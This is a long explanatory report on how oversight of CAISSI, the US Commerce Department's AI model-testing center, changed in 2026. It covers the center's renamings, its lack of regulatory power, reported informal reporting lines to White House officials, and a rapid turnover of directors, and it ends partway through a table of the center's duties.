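# Changes in 2026 to the oversight of CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center

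## What the center is and where it sits in government

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's institute for measurement science and technical standards. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026.

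The center gets about $10 million a year, which is very little for the work it does. CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* called it a key hub for federal assessment of threats from AI systems. During 2026 the center had three heads and stopped publishing its research, and several press reports described White House officials taking a larger part in running it. Public documents establish some of these changes, while the evidence for others comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

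### What the center does

Most of the center's work is model evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or both. For example, testers might ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw and count how often it succeeds, or they might try to get it to help with a chemical weapon. According to NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute limits this national-security testing to unclassified work and tells the center to concentrate on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

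The center also examines foreign models. It tracks how widely people adopt them, compares their abilities with those of American models, and looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a system. One assessment on the page covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, so the center could test it without asking Z.ai for anything.

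The center can test an unreleased American model only if the developer allows it, so it relies on voluntary testing agreements. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also pointed out two gaps: some frontier developers had no such agreement, and the agreements did not provide for making the testing public.

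The rest of the job is less visible. The center helps companies write voluntary standards, works with other agencies on test methods, and argues abroad against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome for American technology. It shares NIST's AI work with the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and broader part of the institute. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas:

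- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions in favor of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The word "safety" appears in none of them, though "secure deployment" covers some of the same ground.

### What it cannot do

The center cannot license a model, block its release or fine its developer. A company that declines a test, or fails one and releases the model anyway, faces no penalty from the center. Whitford (2026), in *US AI standards director Chris Fall departs after brief tenure*, used the usual term for such a body, "non-regulatory".

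*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compares CAISSI's work with federal car safety testing. Federal highway safety officials crash-test cars, publish the results and then prescribe national standards. CAISSI can test an AI model if the developer gives it access, but nobody is required to follow the standards it helps write.

President Trump kept to this approach when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, states that those provisions may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional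 Research Service pointed out that major developers may decline to take part, which is a weakness of any voluntary arrangement.

The federal government as a whole still has some power over AI companies. The same analysts briefly mention that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. They do not credit the center with any part in that, and its published duties include no power to make such a demand.

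### The formal line of authority

The center's director formally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick reports to the President. The NIST director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, according to NIST's organization chart.

Arvind Raman is the director of NIST. He was confirmed by a vote of 46 to 43 on May 18, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics page *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, and *NIST Organizational Updates* (Boeckl, 2026) presented him as director four weeks later. Since July he has also been the center's acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so he now fills two of the four places in the chain.

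Five offices outside this chain matter to what happened in 2026:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the title that executive orders use.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, heads the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy.
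- The Treasury is the cabinet department for public finance, and Executive Order 14409 gave it the lead on a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can help to find.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.

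None of the five is above the center in the formal chain of command. The center's published duties include coordinating with OSTP, as well as with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but this gives OSTP no power to assign the center's work or approve its results. So it was news when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center.

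### Three names

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. The trade publication MeriTalk traces the institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and describes its mission as leading federal work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but the institute stayed open under its old name for more than four months. This suggests that its existence depended less on the order than on the Commerce Secretary's general power to organize the department.

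Lutnick used that power on June 3, 2025, to turn the institute into CAISI. He explained the change in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Under the new plan, Commerce would use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand fast-moving AI systems and find weaknesses in American and foreign ones, and CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

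The complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute had no regulations to enforce and also worked through voluntary agreements. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy in general. The name and emphasis changed more than the function did. The department said CAISI would stay within NIST, and NIST (2025) repeated this in its slides that month. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors this kind of testing. Carson saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and was more worried about whether the center would have enough money and authority.

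The center's third name came from a change in terminology across the executive branch. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* gives the official reason, which is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. NIST's general page on the subject, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last modified it the day after the signing. By October 12, Reuters was calling the center CAISSI. The new name also puts innovation before standards, reversing the order in the old name.

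The order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever federal law already counts as AI, which is much broader than the term's meaning in debates about AI risk, where it refers to a machine far more capable than any human. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), cites the legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. That definition would include a program that recommends films.

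Neither renaming changed the center's legal position. After the 2025 renaming, it stayed in the same institute, under the same Secretary, and still depended on voluntary cooperation. The 2026 order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, and leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. The lawyer Dickey called the immediate change linguistic in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis published the day after the signing. The center's published duties match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

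The order could still have legal effects later. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, which ran out on November 28, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and any accompanying changes to existing laws. Wiley expects the proposals to address the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards, but Congress would have to pass legislation to change the center's legal status.

### Why "independent division" is misleading

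The Associated Press's November story described CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Readers could easily mistake this to mean that CAISSI is an independent agency. In American law, that is a body that Congress has set up outside the cabinet departments, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Trade Commission. Independent agencies are often run by boards whose members serve fixed terms, and statutes have traditionally limited the President's power to dismiss their leaders.

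CAISSI has none of these features. It sits two levels down inside a cabinet department and has a single director instead of a board. A Secretary could rename it and restate its purpose with a press release. Its director also appears to have no job security. According to the same story, as ABC News carried it, one director lost the post within days of being hired. The reporter may have meant something looser, such as a custom of leaving technical findings to technical staff, but a custom would give the staff no legal protection if a superior chose to end it.

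The same story says some critics worry that the executive branch might politicize the center's decisions. The center has always been part of the executive branch, and its superiors at Commerce answer to the same President as Kratsios and Cairncross. If the White House directed the center's staff, it would not violate any statutory independence, but it would bypass the Secretary of Commerce and the NIST director, the two officials formally between the President and the center.

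### Timeline of 2026

- **April:** The center's new director loses the job within days, and Chris Fall takes over.
- **About April:** Lutnick invites Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center, according to an unnamed Commerce official whose account Reuters relayed in October.
- **May 18:** The Senate confirms a new NIST director.
- **June 2:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security.
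- **July 20:** Commerce confirms that Fall has left; Raman becomes acting director.
- **August:** Congress starts asking why the center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.
- **September 29:** Trump signs Executive Order 14434, and the center's third name follows.
- **Early October:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
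- **October 12:** The news site The Information reports a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.
- **November 8:** The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reports that the White House connection has become an informal reporting arrangement for the center's officials.

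## Who supervises the center's staff

Formally, the supervision of the center's staff did not change in 2026. They work for the director, who still reports through NIST to Lutnick. The press has described a second reporting line, from the center to the White House, which seems to have begun around April and was still taking shape in November. No order or memo setting it up appears to be public. The evidence for it comes from a senior Commerce official, a White House official and two former officials, all unnamed.

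### The April invitation

In the earliest known step, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center, according to the senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information. Reuters relayed this on October 12 and dated the invitation to six months earlier, around mid-April. In the same month, the center lost one director within days and gained another. Nobody has said whether the invitation came before or after these changes, so it is unclear whether Lutnick was reacting to the trouble over the director's post.

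"Co-manage" has no fixed meaning in federal personnel law. It could mean that Kratsios and Cairncross chose which models the center tested, approved its results, or just joined a regular call. In Reuters' report, the Commerce official said only that the two men were invited, not whether they accepted or how much time they gave to the work.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement involved little supervision at first. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published on June 18, described the people then running AI policy, starting with Lutnick. It reported that Chris Fall, then the center's director, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at the G7 summit, and it presented Fall's meetings as part of Lutnick's operation. It described Cairncross's technical meetings separately, in its account of a quarrel with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It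 did not mention Kratsios or any co-management of the center. This is weak evidence, since a short article about who influences the President can easily leave out a management arrangement at a small office. But if two White House officials had been running the center for two months, their role would have been an obvious thing to include.

Lutnick's reasons are also unknown. Sources told Axios that he had once been out of favor, partly because he did not fully understand his department's jurisdiction. He regained favor in June, when he imposed export controls on Anthropic. If his position was weak, he might have wanted to share responsibility for an awkward office with the White House, but no source has given this as his reason.

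### The plan to move three officials

By October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, a White House official told The Information. The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Reuters relayed the report without independently confirming it and could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

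The reason given for the move is hard to reconcile with the April invitation. If Kratsios and Cairncross had been co-managing the center for six months, they shared responsibility for coordinating it, so either their co-management was minimal or it failed to solve the problem. Each source also gave an account that favored their own side. The Commerce official said Lutnick invited the White House in, while the White House official said Commerce was hard to work with. Both said the White House was taking a larger part in running the center, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone because they were on opposite sides of a dispute over control.

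The center is small and its acting director also runs all of NIST, so the senior officials below him presumably do much of the daily management. If the three people being moved took instructions from Kratsios and Cairncross while continuing to manage their colleagues, the White House could direct most of the center's work without moving anyone else. If they gave up their posts, the center would lose experienced managers, and the White House would have no more control over the remaining staff than before. The White House official spoke of moving the center's leadership, which suggests that the plan was for the three to keep their management roles.

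The White House also needed people who understand AI models. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy and senior adviser, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, which further reduced the administration's technical expertise. The center was an obvious place to find replacements. Needing experts would be a more ordinary motive than wanting to control test results, and it would lead to much the same reporting line.

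There seems to be no public report that the three officials ever moved. Nobody has published their names either, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

### The November report

Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported the third step in the November 8 story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials told Burke that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials, whom Burke described as knowing about "ongoing conversations", spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

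The story leaves out who made the request, which matters because Lutnick is entitled to tell the center's staff to keep the White House informed or to follow its priorities. A White House aide who went straight to the staff would be bypassing him. The April invitation makes it more likely that Lutnick at least agreed to the request, but this is a guess, since the request came seven months later.

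"Report" is also ambiguous. It can mean that staff brief the White House on what they find, as many agencies routinely do, or that they take orders from it. The second meaning seems more likely, though the wording does not rule out the first. A briefing is not normally described as a reporting arrangement, so "informally" would be an odd word to use for a routine one. Critics would also have less reason to worry about a briefing than about the arrangement as ABC News presented it.

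According to the headline, the center's staff were already reporting to the White House, but in the text the two former officials described only a request. If the conversations were still going on when the story appeared, the staff may not yet have settled into a new routine. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

### Whether the reports describe one arrangement

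The change reported in October involved three senior officials, who would physically move and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The change reported in November involved the center's officials more generally, who would report informally to a single unnamed office. Kratsios and Cairncross ran separate offices, so the unnamed one could have been OSTP, the National Cyber Director's office or another part of the White House.

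There may have been two arrangements. The three senior officials might have moved to the White House as planned, and then someone asked the people still at Commerce to follow them informally. In that case, the November story would describe a further expansion of White House supervision.

A simpler reading is that both reports concern the same effort at different stages. On this reading, the White House wanted the center's leaders closer to it, and an informal request took the place of a formal move that had not happened yet or had run into difficulties. This would explain why Burke's sources described an informal arrangement and ongoing conversations less than four weeks after The Information reported the plan. It would also explain why the November story, as ABC News carried it, mentioned a request to report but no relocation. On balance this reading is more likely, but a single personnel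 document could disprove it.

The November report adds some independent support. Burke's sources were former officials, while The Information's were a senior Commerce official and a White House official, so the two outlets probably didn't rely on the same people. But former officials may know about events after their departure only from friends who stayed. The evidence is good enough to believe that the White House sought a direct line to the center's staff, but there is much less evidence about what the staff were supposed to do differently.

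### How an agency can change who supervises its staff

Federal law gives officials several ways to change who directs an employee. These methods differ greatly in how they affect who can assign the employee's work, write the annual performance rating and remove the employee.

| Instrument | Who assigns the work | Who writes the rating | Who can remove the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail to the White House | The borrowing office | The home agency, usually with comments from the borrower | The home agency; the borrower can only send the employee back |
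| Transfer to the White House | The new employer | The new employer | The new employer |
| Delegation inside Commerce | The official who receives the authority | The same official, if the delegation covers personnel | The same official, if the delegation covers removals |
| Department organization order | The head of the Commerce office that the order names | Supervisors in that office | Officials in that office, within civil service rules |
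| Informal instruction | In practice, the person whom the superior names | The existing supervisor | The existing chain of command |

A detail is a loan of an employee, who keeps the same employer, grade and permanent job and returns to that job when the loan ends. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, ruled in 1985 that an agency generally may not lend staff for free, but it made an exception for work that also serves the lending agency's own purposes. Testing AI models for the White House would probably qualify, in which case Commerce could keep paying three people who took their daily instructions from Kratsios and Cairncross.

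A transferred employee leaves Commerce permanently for a job at the other agency, which needs a vacant position and the money to pay for it. The employee normally has to agree. OSTP is a small office that has long borrowed many of its people from other agencies, so a detail would be easier. A transfer would also end Commerce's authority over the employee, so Lutnick could no longer rate, discipline or recall them.

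Moving the whole center would be even harder. Congress funds it through the Commerce Department, and the law that let presidents reorganize departments by sending Congress a plan lapsed in 1984. A President who wanted to move the center into the White House would probably need new legislation, or at least a new source of funds.

Delegation is a poor way to arrange co-management between a department and the White House. A 1950 reorganization plan gave the Secretary of Commerce most of the department's functions and let the Secretary delegate them to any of its officers, agencies or employees. Kratsios and Cairncross were none of these. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may generally delegate decisions to subordinates, but need evidence of congressional permission to delegate them to outsiders. That case concerned state regulators,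 so it does not directly address White House officials. It still suggests that Lutnick could ask the two men for advice and follow it every time, but could not easily delegate his legal power over the center to them.

A Commerce department organization order sets out an office's duties and who its head reports to. Lutnick could use one to move the center from NIST to another Commerce office or directly under himself. Such an order binds only the department, so although it could require the center to coordinate with OSTP, it could not make Kratsios the legal supervisor of Commerce employees. The department normally posts these orders, so one that moved the center would probably be publicly known.

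The last method is informal. A superior tells the staff, in a meeting or an email, to treat someone else's requests as coming from the top, with no paperwork or formal change. Suppose a White House official then asks the center to drop a test of one model and start on another. An employee on loan to the White House would have a new assignment. An employee still at Commerce could answer that the request should come through the acting director, but saying so would take courage if the Secretary had invited the official to get involved.

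White House aides have no authority of their own over the center, so their influence depends on whether its staff believe that the President or Lutnick supports their requests.

### Which instrument fits the evidence

An informal instruction is the best explanation. It matches the wording of the November report and is consistent with the April invitation, which seems to have rested only on Lutnick's agreement. If the instruction was informal, Commerce still evaluates, pays and can dismiss the center's staff, but the White House has gained some say over their daily work.

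The planned move of the three officials would need something more formal. A detail is most likely, because it is quick and would let them keep their permanent jobs. They could also return to the center if the next National Cyber Director or the next Secretary wanted a different arrangement. But The Information's report, as Reuters summarized it, did not specify whether the three would change employers, so a transfer is also possible.

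The lack of a public order is fairly strong evidence against a department organization order, but almost no evidence against a detail, because agencies do not usually publish the paperwork for lending a few employees. Three details could have begun in October without any public trace.

An informal reporting line also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. If someone at the White House asked the center to delay a test, there might be no document showing who made the decision, and the acting director could truthfully say that the formal chain of command had not changed. If staff were on a formal detail, an investigator could at least ask Commerce for the start date, the duties and the name of the borrowing office.

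### Other offices in the Commerce Department

The center stayed in NIST. None of the reports describes another Commerce office gaining or losing supervision of it, and none of the accounts of the new reporting line mentions the Information Technology Laboratory, where NIST does its other AI work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers Commerce's export controls, would be the most likely candidate for a larger role. Export controls became the department's strongest tool against an AI company in June, when Lutnick signed the letter that led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Axios, this in effect created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other AI companies. The bureau might well want the center's technical advice on export control decisions, but nothing suggests that it became the center's supervisor.

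Within Commerce, Secretary Lutnick's position changed the most. He kept every formal power he had over the center in January, but according to the unnamed officials, he agreed to run it jointly with two people who did not work for him.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, so the choice brought AI policy closer to them. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is far from Clayton's usual work.

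Trump announced the force in a social media post. He tasked it with coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in super intelligence, and said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) named three other members: Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the chief technology officer at the Pentagon. The force was to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff.

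Those names do not include Kratsios, Cairncross, or anyone from Commerce or NIST. The list may have been incomplete, but it would have been odd to leave all of them out if Trump had wanted the force to direct the government's testing of AI models. The story did not mention the center.

Clayton's two roles give him little formal power over the center. The Director of National Intelligence has legal authority over the intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department is not one of them. "AI czar" is an informal title. A czar can call meetings, settle disputes between departments and tell them what the President wants, which can amount to a great deal of power if the President backs the czar. But Clayton cannot use the title to assign work to the center's staff or dismiss them.

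The October plan also suggests that the White House did not mean the Super Intelligence Force to run the center. Trump had already put Clayton in charge of the force by October 12, yet the three officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross instead of him. This is weak evidence, because the plan may have been written before Clayton's appointment and not updated.

In November the White House answered the Associated Press's questions about the center with a statement that Trump had formally established the force, according to the story on ABC News. This reads more like a general statement about AI policy from a press office that did not want to discuss the center than a hint that the center now came under Clayton. "Formally established" implies that there is a founding document, which might spell out the force's authority over other agencies, but none appears to be public.

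### New people at the White House end

On November 6, two days before the Associated Press story, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff from November 9 (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). If the force reports to the chief of staff rather than to Wiles personally, Clayton now reports to Trump and Miller.

Accounts of Wiles's role differ, so it is unclear how much the center loses by her departure. In June, Axios described her as not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, although she had helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, which appeared after she had left the post, described her as the undisputed coordinator of the departments and agencies working on AI for the previous eight months. That period would have begun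 in about the spring, when Lutnick made his invitation. Her role may have grown after June and looked larger in hindsight. If The Information is right, Kratsios and Cairncross may have been co-managing the center within a system that Wiles ran. Nobody has reported that Miller took over her coordinating role.

News that Cairncross was leaving came out on November 19, eleven days after the report of the informal reporting line. Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early enough for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They also heard that the departure was amicable. But according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026), Miller had reportedly pushed for the departure and argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

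Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting National Cyber Director. It is unclear whether she also inherited a share in managing the center. Lutnick's invitation presumably ended when Cairncross left if it was to him personally, but if it was to the office, Davies could take it up, and the three officials could report to her and Kratsios under the October plan. A written delegation or detail agreement would normally settle this by naming a person or a post. Under an informal arrangement, it depends on what Lutnick, Kratsios and Davies now agree.

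## The director's post

The center's director is best placed to refuse instructions from outside the chain of command, but the post is weak. No statute creates it, it does not require Senate confirmation, and it has no fixed term. In 2026 one director lasted four days, by most accounts, and the next about three months. Since July the head of NIST has done the job in addition to his own.

### Appointment and removal

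The Senate confirms appointees to offices that Congress has written into law, such as the director of NIST. Congress has never written the center director's post into law, so the Commerce Department can fill it much as it fills other management jobs.

The Secretary of Commerce formally chooses the director but can leave the choice to the NIST director. Under Biden, Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of the people "we've selected" when the Commerce Department announced members of the institute's leadership team. In April 2026 a Commerce spokesman announced the new director, and by July the NIST director was reviewing candidates for the next one. This suggests that the Secretary decides on NIST's recommendation, although nobody seems to have described the procedure publicly.

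How easily Commerce can dismiss a director depends on the type of appointment. Neither Commerce nor NIST appears to have published the type for anyone who held the post in 2026. The department can dismiss a political appointee in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers, at any time without giving a reason. A career member spends a year on probation and after that can generally be dismissed only for misconduct or poor performance. Neither type would have given much protection to a director who had been there for four days or three months.

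The President does not appoint the center's director, but the White House personnel office normally clears political appointees across departments. The President can also dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who is therefore unlikely to keep a subordinate the White House wants gone. So the White House may in practice make a decision that only Commerce can legally carry out, as seems to have happened in April.

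### Collin Burns

Burns, an AI researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The center had probably lacked a permanent director for more than a year when Commerce picked him. According to Fortune (2025), Elizabeth Kelly, who led the center under Biden, announced her departure in February 2025, when NIST also had no permanent head. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed only a chief of staff, Andrew Kane, for the center.

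Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

There are two versions of how Burns lost the job. Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's version on April 23 in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to the department, Burns was still onboarding when it "decided to move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

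The Washington Post published the other version the next day. According to MeriTalk's summary, Burns was already director and was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

These versions are partly compatible, since people often start a federal job before they finish onboarding, but they differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell's original story in The Daily Signal said that Burns would leave CAISI, which implied that he was already there, and the outlet later corrected it. Most later accounts agree with the Post. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, for example, reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. But these accounts may all rely on the Post's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

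The Post's version is still more likely because, unlike the department's own statement, it explains why Commerce changed its mind about a man it had chosen only days earlier.

No public account names the official who gave the order. If the Post is right that the White House "realized" only later where Burns had worked, then Commerce had probably picked him without a thorough White House check, which would have found his years at Anthropic on his public LinkedIn profile. Commerce would then have lost control of its own hire. If Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center only afterwards, he may have wanted to prevent another surprise.

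One reasonable argument against hiring Burns was that he might have had to stay out of some of the center's most important work, because it tests models from Anthropic, his recent employer. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters that involve a recent employer for a year, unless an ethics officer gives permission. But Commerce could have let a deputy handle Anthropic, and almost anyone who had recently built frontier models at a company the center tests would have the same problem. None of the reports gives this as the reason for his removal.

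### Chris Fall

Commerce replaced Burns, who had spent his recent years at AI companies, with Fall, a career manager of government research. Fall was already senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, Bennet reported, and before that was a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had also worked at OSTP.

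Fall resigned on or shortly before July 20. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation that day without giving a reason, according to Rozen, a Reuters reporter. A spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately reach Fall.

An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. The official said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks and that Commerce expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks".

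Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), relayed a different account in an August 13 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, and he asked for the justification. Earlier in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, which does not contradict the reporting because a resignation can be forced. Khanna added no evidence to the press reports, so his letter is not a second source for the claim.

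The department's explanation that Fall was an interim director also has problems. In April its spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. Commerce could have made him acting director, the usual title for a temporary head, but did not. A temporary director would also normally stay until a successor was ready, but Fall left with none in place, and the department had to ask the head of NIST to fill in.

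On the other hand, Commerce needed someone within days of dropping Burns, and an adviser who already worked there was an obvious emergency choice. The claim about the search is also plausible. Raman took his oath on June 30, according to Axios, so he could have spent nearly three weeks searching before Fall's departure became public. If so, Commerce was planning to replace Fall while he was still in the job.

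The evidence best fits the view that Commerce intended to replace Fall but did not plan for him to leave when he did. He may have quit because he knew his superiors were looking for someone else, or because someone at the White House wanted him out sooner. The public evidence does not show which. In October he became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

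### Arvind Raman, acting director

Raman came to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. The Senate confirmed him in May (WBIW, *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology*, 2026). The vote covered only his NIST post, because Fall was running the center at the time.

When Fall left, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that Raman would "continue to oversee" the center and would also be its acting director, so he now supervises himself. Before July, the NIST director could question or reverse the center director's decisions about a test or a report before they reached Lutnick. Now the person running the center reports directly to Lutnick, which removes a layer of review and one of the two people who could have objected to an order from above.

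Commerce's formal control is as strong as before, and in one respect stronger. To get something from the center through the proper channel, the White House has to go to Lutnick or Raman, both Senate-confirmed Commerce officials. Raman also has more standing in Washington than Burns or Fall had as director, and his position as head of the center may be more secure than that of a permanent director. The President can dismiss him at will, since the NIST director has no fixed term, but replacing him would require a new nominee and another Senate vote, whereas replacing Burns took a few days.

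Raman's time is the main difficulty. NIST has a budget of more than $1 billion a year and works on everything from atomic clocks to fire safety, and the center gets less than 1% of that money. A full-time director would have little to do except argue for the center to get more staff, access to companies' unreleased models, and a seat at the meeting where the White House divides up the testing work. Raman has to weigh each of these requests against the needs of the rest of NIST, and when the center and a laboratory want the same money, he has to represent both.

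He may also learn late, or never, that someone from the White House has called the center's staff. An informal reporting line is therefore easier to set up than under a full-time director.

### How much the vacancy has mattered

Khanna called the delay in finding a director dangerous and pointed to Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, a few days before news of Fall's resignation. But the center's scientists and engineers can evidently do a good deal without a permanent director. Before the end of July, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. A NIST news list saved on December 5 includes the center's request for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

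The center's influence is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. NDTV described the center as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. Both outlets were describing the period when Fall was still director, so the vacancy cannot explain the center's limited role. CyberScoop gave almost the opposite account, writing that the White House had made the center's work one of its key ways to judge which models are a real advance. Both accounts could be true if officials valued the center's test results but did not much want its advice on policy.

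A full-time director therefore does not guarantee influence. Not having one probably still hurts the center, because it is already struggling to get into the meetings and now has nobody whose main job is to attend them.

### The search for a successor

Commerce had not announced a permanent director by November 8, when the Associated Press story appeared, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The center's NIST page named no director on November 24, and the news list of December 5 included no appointment. This is not conclusive, because NIST does not always announce appointments prominently; it confirmed Fall's to MeriTalk by email. But reporters were following the post closely and would probably have reported a new director. By December 5, almost twenty weeks had passed since the promise of an announcement in the coming weeks.

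Commerce has no deadline for appointing a permanent director. The federal law that limits how long acting officials can serve, usually to 210 days, covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and this one does not. Raman can stay acting director for as long as Lutnick wants him to.

Nobody has explained the delay, but the job would be hard to fill for two reasons. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked at one of a few companies, and after what happened to Burns, anyone who had worked at Anthropic would expect trouble. A candidate would also want to know whether they would really answer to Raman, Lutnick or someone at the White House, and it is not clear that anyone could have given a firm answer in the autumn of 2026.

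### Other departures

The center has also lost other staff, but little about this is public. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried mentioned departures without giving names, numbers or reasons. SAN counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. It did not name the first, who was presumably Kelly, although she left about seventeen months before Fall.

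The departures of unnamed staff may matter more than those of the directors, because the center relies on its senior staff while Raman is only partly available. If the three officials in the October plan that Reuters relayed also gave up their posts, he would have to replace them while still looking for a director.

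## How testing work was divided after the June executive order

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the National Security Agency the most important decision in testing frontier models, which is whether a model is so good at hacking that the government should see it early. CAISSI has no assigned part in that decision. The order does not mention CAISSI by name or change its published duties.

### The published duties

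Lutnick gave the center six duties in June 2025, and SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reproduced them at the time. NIST still listed all six on the center's web page in November 2026, with small changes in wording.

| Duty | Change in wording by November 2026 |
|---|---|
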